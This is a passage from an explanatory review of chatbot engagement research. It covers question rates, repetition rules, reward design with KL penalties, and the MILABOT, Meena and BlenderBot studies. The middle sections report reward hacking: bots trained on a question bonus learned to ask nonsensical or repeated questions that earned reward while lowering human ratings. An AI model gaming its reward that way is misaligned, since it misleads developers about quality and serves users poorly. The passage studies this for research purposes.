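See and colleagues tested 28 configurations, each with more than 100 crowdworkers, and also had crowdworkers talk to each other for comparison. After six turns, the judge answered eight questions about engagingness, interestingness, inquisitiveness, listening, repetition, fluency, making sense and whether the partner seemed human. Most answers were on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers adjusted the averages because some judges are more generous than others.

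| Version | Replies with a question | Engagingness | Listening | Interestingness | Fluency | Making sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 81% | 2.29 | 2.47 | 2.29 | 3.09 | 3.35 |
| Repetition control | 50% | 2.82 | 3.10 | 2.84 | 3.53 | 3.58 |
| Repetition control and more questions | 66% | 2.99 | 3.11 | 2.92 | 3.54 | 3.47 |
| Repetition control and rarer words | 46% | 2.96 | 3.20 | 2.94 | 3.45 | 3.54 |
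| Human partner | 29% | 3.04 | 3.32 | 2.92 | 3.36 | 3.68 |

Repetition control gave the largest gain, raising engagingness by 0.53. Tuning the question rate added another 0.17, so repetition control accounted for about three quarters of the total improvement. It also improved every other rating. Judges who had seen only single replies would have missed most of this improvement, because the worst repetition was between one reply and the next.

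Part of that gain probably came from compensating for a poor choice of decoding method. See later wrote that beam search was perhaps not the best choice for chat, because it is a major cause of repetition. A model that sampled its words might have needed the rule much less.

The best question-asking version had a raw engagingness score of 3.1, matching the contest winner, which was trained on about 12 times as much data. No version came close to passing for a person; the best bot scored 2.62 for seeming human, while human partners scored 3.35. Abigail See also suspects that crowdworkers who are paid to play a persona aren't very engaging to talk to, which would make the human engagingness score easy to match.

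### The best question rate depends on the measure

Six configurations differed mainly in how often they asked questions:

| Replies with a question | Engagingness | Listening | Inquisitiveness | Seeming human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 2.84 | 3.10 | 2.36 | 2.46 |
| 17.3% | 2.88 | 3.14 | 2.47 | 2.46 |
| 48.9% | 2.88 | 3.24 | 2.53 | 2.40 |
| 65.7% | 2.99 | 3.11 | 2.66 | 2.35 |
| 79.7% | 2.87 | 2.94 | 2.63 | 2.35 |
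| 99.5% | 2.74 | 3.00 | 2.79 | 2.19 |

Engagingness peaked when the bot asked questions in 65.7 per cent of its replies, more than twice the rate in the human data. The version rated the best listener asked them in 48.9 per cent, and the versions that seemed most human in 17.3 per cent or fewer. The version that asked a question in almost every reply came closest to the ideal inquisitiveness score of 3, which meant that the bot "asked about me a good amount". The right question rate therefore depends on which quality a developer values most.

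The peak at 65.7 per cent is also uncertain. Each average has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the gap of 0.15 between asking questions two-thirds of the time and hardly ever asking them could easily be chance. The evidence that constant questions lower enjoyment is somewhat stronger, with a gap of 0.25, but the change that allowed the 99.5 per cent version to ask so many questions also made it repeat itself more, which may explain some of its lower score.

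Other configurations reached nearly the same engagingness without extra questions. One was a comparison bot for the relatedness experiments, with stricter repetition rules that also stopped it from repeating word pairs within a reply or copying the user's. It scored 2.97 while asking questions in 45 per cent of its replies. See and colleagues noticed this only after they had built the question versions on the weaker rules, so they never tested whether extra questions would improve the better bot. People scored 3.04 with far fewer questions. The ratings suggest that a question rate from almost none to about 80 per cent made little difference to enjoyment.

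Only 11.9 per cent of the judges who talked to the 99.5 per cent version, which asked questions constantly, chose the answer "Asked about me too much", yet that version had the lowest engagingness of the six. Judges may enjoy a conversation less without blaming the questions, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a bot asks the right number of questions. The wording probably also affected the answers, because judges had to rate how much their partner had tried to get to know them, and the instructions had told both of them to get to know each other.

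See and colleagues warn that people may be less tolerant of incessant questions in real social conversations than in an artificial task like this one. The conversations also lasted only six turns, which gave participants little time to tire of the questions.

### Rarer words, and a second test of the same conversations

Judges rated the bot that used rarer words as more engaging and a better listener than the repetition-controlled bot, but slightly less fluent and sensible. The best weight for word rarity was 4, which made the bot's vocabulary about as rare as that of humans. At a weight of 8, the engagingness score fell to 2.39, not far above the uncontrolled model's.

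The gain in interestingness was only 0.10. This surprised the researchers, so they showed new judges pairs of finished conversations and asked which bot was more interesting. The bot with a weight of 4 beat the repetition-controlled bot in 75.5 per cent of comparisons, and the bot with a weight of 6 did so in 84.1 per cent, even though weights 4 and 6 had originally received almost the same interestingness rating. One explanation the researchers offer is that the original judges had rated how interesting the task was, which the bots could do little to change.

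The relatedness control didn't improve any rating. The researchers had read 100 examples and judged that a moderate setting made the bot less likely to ignore the user. Crowdworkers rated the bot a slightly worse listener at that setting, perhaps because its replies made less sense.

Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, applied side-by-side comparison to engagingness too. They reused the study's conversation logs and asked judges which speaker they would prefer to talk to for a long conversation. The repetition-controlled bot lost to the inquisitive bot in 58 per cent of comparisons and to the bot with rarer words in 66 per cent. The bot with rarer words beat the inquisitive bot in 59 per cent. The contest winner beat each of these two by 52 to 48, close to a tie.

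In the 2019 ratings, the question-asking and rare-word bots were both within 0.1 of human engagingness. In side-by-side comparisons, however, judges preferred the human to the question-asking bot 71 per cent of the time, and to the rare-word bot only 52 per cent of the time. The judges were asked about a *long* conversation, which may explain some of the difference, since a bot that is pleasant for six turns could become tiring after sixty. They were also reading the questions instead of answering them. Still, if a developer could add only one of the two rules, this test favours rarer words.

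### Questions to people who chose to chat

The Alexa Prize gives some idea of how the results carry over to unpaid users who can leave whenever they like. See co-led the Stanford team whose socialbot, Chirpy Cardinal, took second place in the 2019–20 competition. The team designed it to ask a question on every turn, and some users told it "you ask too many questions", according to a Stanford AI Lab blog post. Stanford HAI's *How to Create Better Chatbot Conversations* (2021) likens the bot's style to an interrogator's.

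See and Manning (2021), in *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, explain that the team chose the design because users didn't know what to say when the bot gave them no clear direction, but constant questions could tire them. They also confirmed the importance of repetition, which was the error users tolerated least and predicted six of the eight kinds of dissatisfaction they tracked, including criticism of the bot and requests to stop. In 12 per cent of the replies they sampled, the bot asked for something the user had already said. A rule that counts question marks would reward these replies like any other question.

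Hardy, Paranjape and Manning (2021), in *Effective Social Chatbot Strategies for Increasing User Initiative*, then tried replacing some of Chirpy's questions with statements. Users took more initiative, measured by the length and variety of their replies and the number of noun phrases in them. Statements alone worked better than questions or a mixture of the two. A bonus for question marks assumes that asking more questions increases engagement, but here asking fewer increased how much users said, which is a form of engagement, though they did not necessarily enjoy the conversations more.

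*Let's Get Personal* (Bowden and Walker, 2023) did measure enjoyment, in a randomised experiment with another Alexa Prize bot, Athena. Three quarters of users got a version that sometimes asked playful personal questions, such as whether they would rather own a lion or a gorilla, and the rest got a version without them. Among all conversations of more than six exchanges, the version with "would you rather" questions had an average rating of 3.71 out of 5 and the version without them 3.78, and the lengths were nearly identical. These figures don't support the paper's claim that the questions improved both ratings and length. A second trial, with open-ended hypothetical questions, found no significant difference either.

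The reported gain in length appears only in conversations with at least one of the new questions, and the gain in ratings is statistically significant only in those with at least two. Conversations with two or more "would you rather" questions had an average rating of 4.27 and lasted 58 exchanges, compared with 22 exchanges for the version without them. But Athena asked each type of question at most once per topic, so users heard a second question of the same type only if they stayed long enough to reach a second topic, and people who were already enjoying the conversation were more likely to do that.

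## The 2019 MIT Media Lab experiments on rewarding questions

In 2019, the same year as the PersonaChat study, a group centred on the MIT Media Lab trained chatbots using reinforcement learning with a bonus for asking questions, and let training determine how often the bots asked them. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used recorded conversations with people in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). Saleh, Jaques and colleagues used simulated conversations in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (2020, first released in 2019). Each paper reports a bot that earned the bonus by asking questions so mechanically that people gave it very low ratings.

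### Rewards computed from transcripts

*Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues, 2019) bases the group's case for rewarding questions on psychological research on active listening, including the value of follow-up questions. It turns this research into a score for question words and question marks, which is a big simplification. A follow-up question depends on what the other person has just said, but "What do you do for fun?" gets the same score after any message.

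They also compared the 100 best-rated and 100 worst-rated conversations with their bots. People talked for longer and used more words in the best-rated ones, so both measures looked like reasonable rewards. But the researchers warned in the same paper that a bot that only asked questions when talking to itself could end up with less varied replies and lower ratings.

For *Way Off-Policy*, the group put a range of chatbots on a website and recorded 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply. They computed the rewards from the transcripts, so they could try a new reward without collecting new conversations.

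| Reward | How the group computed it |
|---|---|
| User sentiment | A model predicts which of 64 emojis would suit the user's reply, and positive emojis score higher |
| Laughter | Number of strings such as "ha" and "lol" in the user's reply |
| Words typed | Number of words in the user's reply |
| Conversation length | γ^(*N* − *n*) × *N* for turn *n* of a conversation with *N* turns |
| Similarity | How close the vectors for the user's message and the bot's reply are |
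| Questions | 0.5 for a question word (how, what, where, why, when or who) and 0.5 for a question mark |

The first four rewards depend on what the user does next, which the bot can influence but not control. The question reward depends only on the bot's own words, so the bot can always earn it. Even a statement such as "I know who you are" earns half of it.

The length reward spreads credit over the conversation using a discount γ, a number below 1. If γ is 0.5, the value the group reports for its later training runs, turn 9 of a ten-turn conversation earns 5 points and turn 1 earns about 0.02. Most of the credit for a long conversation therefore goes, oddly, to whatever the bot said just before the user left.

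### The bot that asked a question every turn

Learning from a fixed set of recordings is called offline reinforcement learning. It let the researchers inspect a bot before anyone else talked to it, but it also kept the bot from trying out a reply and learning how people responded.

Their starting point was Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each possible next word will bring:

value of a word = reward now + γ × highest estimated value among the words that could follow

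The vocabulary had 20,000 words, and the recordings covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. For the rest, the estimates were little more than guesses, and taking the highest one favours guesses that are too high. Suppose that 1,000 possible next words are all really worth 1, and that the estimates are wrong by up to 0.5 in either direction. The highest estimate will be close to 1.5, so one of these words will appear much better than the others. A bot in live training would use the word, get a lower reward than estimated and correct the estimate. With fixed recordings, the mistake stays and inflates the estimates for earlier words.

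The plain version of this method, which the group called Batch Q, asked a question in every reply and always used the maximum of 30 tokens (words and punctuation marks). One of its greetings included "how do you work for you... you want to talk to me?" When the user said they did, it began its next reply with "where did you say to me?"

This is a clear case of reward hacking, but the question bonus can't explain all of it, because a well-formed question like "How are you?" would also have earned the full bonus. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by the same group, uses the same transcript to illustrate the overestimation problem. The bonus probably explains why the bot kept asking questions, and the bad estimates probably explain why so many of them made no sense.

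### The KL penalty and a worked example

The group's main remedy was a KL penalty, a cost for moving the trained policy away from the language model it started from. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(*q*, *p*) = Σ *q*(*x*) × [log *q*(*x*) − log *p*(*x*)]

Here *p*(*x*) is the starting model's probability for a reply *x*, *q*(*x*) is the trained policy's probability for it, and Σ adds up the results for all possible replies. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. It becomes large when the policy often gives replies that the starting model would almost never give. Training then maximises

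expected reward − *c* × KL(*q*, *p*)

where *c* sets the strength of the penalty. (The group divided the reward by *c* instead of multiplying the penalty by it, which leads to the same best policy.)

This objective has an exact solution, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives for language models:

best *q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) × exp(reward of *x* / *c*) / *Z*

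*Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that rewrites the objective as *c* log *Z* minus *c* times the divergence between *q* and the distribution in this formula. The first term is the same for every policy, and a divergence is never negative, so a policy does best by matching the formula exactly.

Suppose the starting model asks a question in 30 per cent of its replies, and the reward is 1 for a question and 0 otherwise. With no penalty, the best policy always asks a question. With *c* = 1, questions get a weight of 0.3 × exp(1), or 0.815, and other replies keep their weight of 0.7. Dividing 0.815 by the total of 1.515 gives a question rate of 54 per cent. With *c* = 0.2, the weight for questions is 0.3 × exp(5), or 44.5, and the question rate rises to 98 per cent.

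The table shows the value of the objective at several question rates, calculated before rounding the rates:

| Replies with a question | KL divergence | Objective with *c* = 1 | Objective with *c* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (starting model) | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 54% | 0.122 | **0.416** | 0.514 |
| 98% | 1.111 | −0.126 | **0.762** |
| 100% | 1.204 | −0.204 | 0.759 |

A bot that always asks questions does worse than an unchanged bot under the stronger penalty, but almost as well as the best policy under the weaker one.

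The formula also shows why the penalty should keep a bot's language sensible. The formula multiplies the probability of every question by the same factor, about 1.8 when *c* = 1, so a garbled question that the starting model would produce once in a million replies stays extremely rare. Common questions also keep their relative proportions, so the ideal policy doesn't settle on a single one. Actual training only approximates this ideal.

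The researchers set *c* to 2 in their experiments, which would give a question rate of 41 per cent in this example. Their rewards were on different scales and they applied the penalty word by word, so this figure doesn't estimate how often their bots asked questions. For each word, the objective added the log of the word's probability under the starting model and subtracted the log of its probability under the policy. The first term favours realistic language, and the second encourages variety by keeping the policy from putting all its probability on one word.

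### Higher rewards and lower ratings

For *Way Off-Policy*, 90 crowdworkers talked to the bots and gave 718 ratings, scoring quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7. The original results left out the starting model, which Jaques and colleagues added when they repeated the figures in an appendix in 2020. Each total below is the sum of the five scores, from 5 to 35, and the margins are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

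| Bot | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.11 | 4.34 | 4.66 | 18.59 ± 1.76 |
| Combined rewards, no KL penalty (Batch Q) | 1.87 | 2.36 | 2.20 | 10.92 |
| Combined rewards, KL penalty | 2.33 | 3.73 | 2.82 | 14.67 ± 1.82 |
| Question reward only, KL penalty | 2.29 | 4.31 | 3.31 | 14.71 ± 1.63 |
| Length reward only, KL penalty | 2.20 | 3.61 | 3.02 | 13.57 ± 1.84 |
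| User sentiment reward only, KL penalty | 2.47 | 4.05 | 3.23 | 15.40 ± 1.49 |

(The Batch Q total here is the sum of its five scores. The papers print 11.91, which doesn't match them.)

The penalty clearly helped, but every trained bot had a lower average than the starting model. For the question-only bot, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since the two confidence intervals don't overlap. Its fluency was almost the same as the starting model's but its diversity was much lower, so the penalty seems to have preserved its grammar better than its variety.

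*Way Off-Policy* acknowledges in a footnote that training increased the rewards over the starting model without improving the quality ratings. This looks like an understatement once the missing row is restored.

The 2020 study repeated the experiment with a simpler starting model and 46,061 recorded pairs, about three times as many as before. 80 crowdworkers gave 600 ratings, about 40 for each bot. The starting model scored 16.03 and the best bot trained on the combined rewards scored 12.18, again with no overlap between the confidence intervals. Training did increase users' positive sentiment and laughter, which the rewards measured, but people still thought the conversations were worse.

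Jaques and colleagues suspect repetition was responsible. The trained bots repeated themselves more than the starting model, perhaps because they had learned to stick to the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards in a small dataset. When the researchers trained bots on one reward at a time, the bot trained to avoid repetition had the highest average, 15.48, while the question-only bot scored 14.05. The margins of error are about 2 points, so this ranking could be due to chance, and neither average exceeded the starting model's.

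The group also checked which rewards were higher for replies that users had upvoted. The reward for conversation length wasn't higher for those replies, and the group dropped it from the combined reward. The reward for questions kept a weight of 0.10, although the appendix doesn't list questions among the bot behaviours that correlated with votes. Training directly on the votes didn't work well because users didn't vote often enough. Chai, with its millions of users, could avoid that shortage.

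### Training words and training whole replies

Saleh and colleagues defined the question reward more strictly, giving it only to replies that contained both a question word and a question mark. The bot lost points for repeating words from its own earlier turns, except for stop words (very common words such as "the") and question words.

The exception for question words avoids the clash See and colleagues found between the two rules, but it can let a bot repeat some questions without penalty. A typical list would exempt every word in "What do you do?", so a bot could ask it every turn.

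The bots learned by talking to a fixed copy of the starting model. Each speaker had three turns after an opening line from the training data. Unlike the partner in the 2016 experiment, a fixed copy can't adapt to the bot's habits. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had recommended a fixed copy to anyone using their measures as rewards.

Saleh and colleagues compared two ways of training. The first, REINFORCE, works on individual words. After a simulated conversation, it raises the probability of each word the bot used in proportion to the reward that followed. If "What do you do for fun?" earns a point, each of its words becomes more likely in that position. The method has no separate way to learn that asking a question was a good idea but the exact wording didn't matter.

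The second method uses a feature of the underlying model, which doesn't go straight from the conversation to the words. It first draws a vector *z* at random from a distribution that depends on the conversation so far, and then writes the whole reply based on *z*. The vector works a little like a rough plan for the reply, though nobody can read it as one. Saleh and colleagues' method, Variational Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning, trains the choice of *z* as well as the choice of words by minimising

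−[α × *R* × log *p*(*z* given the conversation) + β × *R* × log *p*(words given *z* and the conversation)]

*R* is the discounted reward that followed, and α and β set how strongly it affects each level. If a reply earns a high reward, both the plan and the wording become more likely. Training can therefore favour plans that tend to produce questions without fixing their wording. In the rest of this section, "the utterance-level method" refers to this approach, although it trains the words too.

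The word-level method earned more of the question reward. Saleh and colleagues explain that it "quickly learns to ask a single, repeated question". The utterance-level bot earned less, but its replies were more varied. In one published conversation it asked what the user did for fun, then what they liked to do in their life, then said it was "in the same boat", and finally asked about music. The first two questions are nearly the same, but a person could have asked all three.

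### The longest chats and the lowest ratings

Crowdworkers then talked to ten bots, one for each combination of five rewards and two training methods. They had to stay for at least three turns and could continue for as long as they liked. They rated quality, fluency, diversity and how well the replies related to what they had said, again from 1 to 7.

| Reward and method | Quality | Diversity | Total rating | Average chat length |
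|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, word level | 2.39 | 2.45 | **9.80** | **12.98** |
| Questions, utterance level | 3.27 | 4.47 | **14.14** | 11.68 |
| Repetition, word level | 2.74 | 4.28 | 11.92 | 11.52 |
| Repetition, utterance level | 3.00 | 4.41 | 13.12 | 10.66 |

The word-level question bot had the longest chats of the ten bots but the lowest total rating, so chat length alone would have been a misleading measure of quality. The utterance-level bot had the same reward, but its chats were shorter and its rating was the highest.

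It isn't clear why people stayed longer with a bot that kept asking the same question. Even a bad question gives the user something to answer, and some people may have kept going to find out whether the bot would ever say something different. The users were paid crowdworkers trying out bots, and people chatting for pleasure might well have left sooner.

Across the ten bots, chat length and total rating have a correlation of −0.56, whereas Venkatesh and colleagues found a strong positive correlation among Alexa Prize bots. Without the word-level question bot, the correlation shrinks to about −0.1. The results are therefore better evidence that a bot exploiting a single reward can produce long chats of low quality than that longer chats are generally worse.

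Saleh and colleagues recruited 100 crowdworkers for this study and a second one combined, and give no margins of error for the ratings. In the Jaques studies, the 95 per cent margin on a total of five scores was usually between 1.5 and 2 points. If the margins here were similar, chance would be very unlikely to explain the 4.34-point gap between the two question bots, but it could easily explain the utterance-level question bot's 1.02-point lead over the corresponding repetition bot. The difference of 1.30 in chat length is harder to judge because neither group of researchers reports how much individual chats varied in length.

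The printed totals in this table are also 1.2 to 1.6 points lower than the sums of the four scores, and the paper doesn't explain why. The two question bots rank first and last by either the printed totals or the sums.

The results don't show that rewarding questions improves a chatbot when the training works on whole replies, because the starting model wasn't among the ten bots. It scored 14.27 in the second study, but that was a separate set of ratings. The utterance-level question bot looks slightly worse than the starting model if one uses its printed total, and clearly better if one adds up its scores. Comparisons with the Jaques studies are even less meaningful, since those totals include a fifth score for empathy, and the raters and bots were different.

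The utterance-level bot's questions were more varied, but it also earned less of the question reward, so it may have asked fewer of them. The experiment can't show how much of the bot's success came from better questions and how much from weaker optimisation.

### Combining rewards

Saleh and colleagues' answer to the repeated question was to train on all five rewards at once, so that cheating on one would cost points on another. They rescaled each reward to have the same spread and combined them as follows:

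0.15 × sentiment + 0.25 × questions + 0.5 × repetition + 0.05 × similarity + 0.05 × toxicity

The last term penalises offensive language. Suppose, with invented numbers, that asking a question raises the rescaled question score by 1.5 and reusing the previous turn's wording lowers the repetition score by 1. A new question then gains 0.375. A repeated question also gains 0.375 but loses 0.5 for repetition, so it scores lower than not asking a question.

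The second study tested bots trained on this combination:

| Bot | Diversity | Total rating | Average chat length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.43 | 14.27 | 10.94 |
| Word-level training | 3.67 | 13.84 | 11.60 |
| Utterance-level training | 4.26 | 14.49 | 12.84 |

The word-level bot no longer collapsed, although it was still rated a little below the starting model. The utterance-level bot was rated 0.22 above it, but that lead is far too small to mean much without margins of error. It seems that the combination prevented serious damage, and that the utterance-level bot became less toxic and more positive with no obvious drop in its ratings.

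Saleh and colleagues also take the longer chats as a sign that people were more interested in the utterance-level bot. They may be right, but in their other study the longest chats were with the bot people rated lowest, which is some reason to doubt it.

The Jaques experiments show that combining rewards isn't enough, since Batch Q trained on a combined reward and still asked a question every turn. Most of the other terms depended on the user's reaction, which is hard to predict from recorded conversations, so the question bonus was probably the easiest to increase. In 2020, the combined reward gave 30 per cent of its weight to avoiding repetition, yet Batch Q scored only 1.15 out of 7 for diversity, and even the bots with a KL penalty were more repetitive than the starting model. Offline training may have contributed more to these failures than the choice of rewards. Still, a combination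 helps only if one of its terms detects the shortcut and training responds to that term.

### Limits of staying near the starting model

The KL penalty is now a standard part of language-model training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives essentially the same objective for models that learn from human feedback, but replaces the hand-written rules with a reward model that predicts how people would judge a reply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that without a penalty, training can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring replies that exploit errors in the reward. The 2019 experiments used the penalty for the same reason.

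But the penalty doesn't correct the reward. In the worked example, the question rate of 54 per cent follows from the starting rate, the size of the bonus and *c*. None of these measures how many questions people want, so the rate would match the 65.7 per cent that See and colleagues' judges liked best only by chance. A developer still has to test bots on people to find a good value of *c*.

Penalising departures from the starting model also preserves its faults. If that model rarely asks thoughtful follow-up questions, the penalty discourages the trained model from asking them often, just as it discourages nonsense. If the starting model gives a reply a probability of exactly zero, no reward can make the best policy use it.

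Later evidence on whether the KL penalty improves results is mixed. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a finding that an explicit KL penalty let models gain more proxy reward at the same distance from the starting model, but no more true reward, so stopping training early at that distance would have been just as good. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty the most common defence against reward hacking, but reports better results with another method in its experiments on human feedback and mathematics.

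Jaques and colleagues concede that their rewards probably don't cover everything that makes a conversation good. They also argue that a developer may accept somewhat lower ratings in return for a bot that is reliably polite and appropriate. This is a reasonable defence of some rewards, such as Saleh and colleagues' toxicity penalty. It cut the share of replies with a swear word from 1.5 per cent to less than a third of that, which many developers would want even if users didn't enjoy the conversations more. The argument is a much weaker defence of the question bonus, because the only reason to reward questions was to make conversations better.

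## Rules against dullness and repetition in MILABOT, Meena and BlenderBot

The MIT group trained its bots with rewards for questions and variety. The developers of MILABOT, Meena and BlenderBot, three larger chatbots released between 2017 and 2020, mostly applied their rules after training, while the system was composing a reply or choosing among finished ones. A model can't learn to exploit a rule that plays no part in its training, but the rule can still block good replies or miss bad ones.

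### MILABOT's learned scores

A team at the University of Montreal built MILABOT for the 2017 Alexa Prize. It combined 22 sub-models that each proposed replies (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*). One was a version of ELIZA, another asked one of 40 opening questions, such as "Do you have pets?", and others looked up facts, Reddit comments or search results. One sub-model had 35 all-purpose replies, including "I don't know", for when the others produced nothing useful. These replies are much like the dull phrases that the 2016 reward was meant to avoid provoking, so MILABOT depended on its scoring to use them sparingly.

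A few replies had priority, such as the answer to "What is your name?" Otherwise, a neural network scored every candidate and the bot normally sent the one with the highest score. The network received 1,458 features of the conversation and the candidate. Many came from word vectors, but the team also wrote simple yes-or-no features:

| Subject | The feature is 1 if |
|---|---|
| Questions | The reply contains a question word, such as "what" or "where" |
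| Questions | The user's last message contains a question word |
| Generic wording | The reply has only stop words or words of fewer than three characters |
| Overlap | The reply shares a word, other than a stop word, with the user's last message |
| Overlap | The reply shares a word pair with the user's last message |
| Overlap | The reply shares a word pair with one of the recent turns |

Similar features checked for shared names. Training determined how much each feature counted and in what combination, rather than assigning it a fixed bonus or penalty, so a question word could raise a reply's score after a greeting and lower it after a direct question. But the last feature in the table doesn't distinguish the bot's turns from the user's, so it mixes a sign of repetition with a sign of relevance.

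The network learned from 199,678 crowdworker ratings of how appropriate a reply was, from 1 to 5. The team noticed that the crowdworkers often overrated generic replies, which can be acceptable once but become tiresome with repetition. It therefore reintroduced a hand-written penalty for dullness through the training data, lowering every 5 to a 4 for four sub-models that produced many such replies and taking a point off any reply made up entirely of stop words.

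Serban and colleagues then trained several versions of the scoring network and assigned Alexa users to them at random. The scores in this table are the competition's usual ratings from 1 to 5, and the lengths count messages from both sides:

| How the version chose replies | User score | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of two sub-models | 2.86 | 31.8 |
| Trained on crowdworkers' ratings | 2.80 | 34.9 |
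| Trained to match predicted user scores | 2.74 | 27.8 |
| Reinforcement learning from user scores | 2.86 | 37.5 |
| Reinforcement learning from predicted user scores | 2.84 | 34.6 |
| Reinforcement learning in simulated conversations | **3.15** | 30.3 |

The version with the longest conversations scored no higher than the fixed order, which involved no learning. Serban and colleagues consider the longer conversations highly engaging, but also suggest that some users were frustrated and repeated themselves in the hope of a better answer. Across the six versions, score and conversation length were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about −0.1.

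The version that won the first test used fewer generic replies and more facts, news comments and search results. The version trained on users' own scores relied heavily on safe, generic templates. The difference in their scores, which seemed to be good evidence against dull replies, didn't last. The generic version scored 3.06 and the more specific one 2.92 in a second test, then 3.03 and 3.06 in a third. Neither difference was statistically significant. The team suspects that more of the first test's users were children, who may have been more tolerant of risky replies.

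Because MILABOT's conversations were long, its team suggested that it was probably the most engaging bot in the competition. The finalists' conversations averaged only 26 messages, but their average score was 3.31, higher than that of any MILABOT version.

In the first test, users who rated the bot gave the highest scores to the shortest and longest conversations. Averaged over the six versions, conversations of fewer than 10 messages scored 3.08, those of 10 to 19 scored 2.59, those of 20 to 39 scored 2.73, and longer ones scored 3.12. This pattern is tentative, because each version had only 30 to 70 ratings in each length range and many dissatisfied users probably left without rating the bot.

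The subject of a question also mattered. Conversations with the two best versions of MILABOT averaged 3.17 when the opening question was about animals, food or films, and 2.91 when it was about news and politics.

### Meena and the safe dull reply

Google's Meena was a single neural network trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) first evaluated it by asking judges whether each reply made sense in context. A bot can score well on this measure by giving only safe replies. The researchers showed this with GenericBot, which answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Judges considered 70 per cent of its replies sensible, compared with 62 per cent for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft.

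If a reply made sense, judges therefore also had to say whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible answer to "I love tennis", but it would fit dozens of other messages. "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" is specific. The overall score is a simple average:

score = (percentage of sensible replies + percentage of specific replies) / 2

A reply that makes no sense automatically counts as not specific, so a bot can't gain points by mentioning tennis in a meaningless sentence. GenericBot's score falls to 35 per cent, below DialoGPT's 51 per cent. Even a bot whose dull replies always made sense could score no more than 50 per cent.

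In conversations between people, 97 per cent of messages were sensible and 75 per cent were specific, for a score of 86 per cent. More than a fifth of human messages were therefore sensible but generic. A rule that eliminated every generic reply would make a bot less like a person and prevent it from replying "ok" when that is enough.

The score also leaves out empathy and enjoyment, so a bot could plausibly keep its users for years without scoring well. XiaoIce, which Microsoft designed for long-term engagement, scored 31 per cent, the lowest of the bots in the live conversations. The test may have been unfair to it, because most of the volunteers shared one account and probably talked to a limited version.

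Meena had no rule against dull replies. It sampled 20 replies at random from the model's probabilities and sent the most probable one. For "Why do you like the ocean?", beam search produced near-identical lines such as "I don't like the ocean. I love it.", while random sampling produced replies about snorkelling, Hawaii and growing up in the desert. Choosing from 20 samples scored about 10 percentage points higher than sending a single sample, but choosing from 400 made the replies less sensible.

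Sampling worked well partly because the model was good. Across versions of Meena, accuracy in predicting human messages accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in the score. This supports the suspicion that some early rules against dullness compensated for weak models.

Repetition was harder to fix. In about a third of conversations, the version without extra rules began repeating its earlier turns towards the end. When one user asked whether it would like to visit Japan, it answered "I'd love to go to Japan too." It gave almost the same answer to "are you lying to me?" and to several later messages.

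Meena's developers added a rule that discarded any candidate sharing a long sequence of words with an earlier turn. The words had to be in the same order but not necessarily next to each other, so the rule could catch repeats with small changes. Meena's score rose from 74 to 79 per cent, but the final version also had a filter for offensive replies, so the repetition rule may not account for the whole increase. The rule could also block reasonable replies. "I'd love to go to Paris too" is a sensible answer to a new question, but it shares almost every word with the earlier answer about Japan.

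### BlenderBot's minimum length

Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, returned to beam search for Facebook's BlenderBot and controlled it with two simple rules. The first set a minimum reply length of 20 tokens (words or parts of words). A model ends its reply by choosing an end marker, and the rule made that marker unavailable until the reply reached the minimum. The model could still begin with "I don't know", but it then had to add something.

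The other rule blocked any sequence of three tokens that had already appeared in the reply or the conversation. If the bot had already asked "Do you have any pets?", it couldn't use "do you have" again. This works like an infinite penalty in weighted decoding.

To test the rules, Roller and colleagues let copies of a model with 2.7 billion parameters talk to each other. Judges read pairs of conversations and chose the speaker they would prefer for a long conversation:

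| Rule | Preferred with the rule | Preferred without it |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 tokens | 52% | 48% |
| At least 10 tokens | 68% | 32% |
| At least 20 tokens | 83% | 17% |
| At least 40 tokens | 82% | 18% |
| No repeats from the conversation | 50% | 50% |
| No repeats within the reply | 54% | 46% |
| No repeats from either | 59% | 41% |

The gains from blocking repeats could all be due to chance, but the 20-token minimum had a very large effect. By comparison, judges preferred the model with 2.7 billion parameters to one with 90 million only 57 per cent of the time.

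The minimum length also improved BlenderBot's results when crowdworkers talked to it. Judges who compared these conversations with Meena's published ones were evenly split when BlenderBot had no minimum, but preferred BlenderBot 75 per cent of the time when it had one. In comparisons with conversations between two people, the share of judgements favouring BlenderBot rose from 21 to 49 per cent. The bot's average reply grew from 9.5 tokens to 21.3, so most replies ended almost as soon as the rule allowed. People talking to each other averaged 18.0 tokens.

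Users also wrote more, averaging 16.3 tokens per message instead of 11.3. The rule therefore seems to have raised both engagement and engagingness. Judges may have liked longer replies partly because they seemed to show more effort, although doubling the minimum to 40 tokens brought no further gain. Nobody measured helpfulness, and a user who wants a yes or no gains little from a reply of at least 20 tokens.

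### Faults that the rules missed

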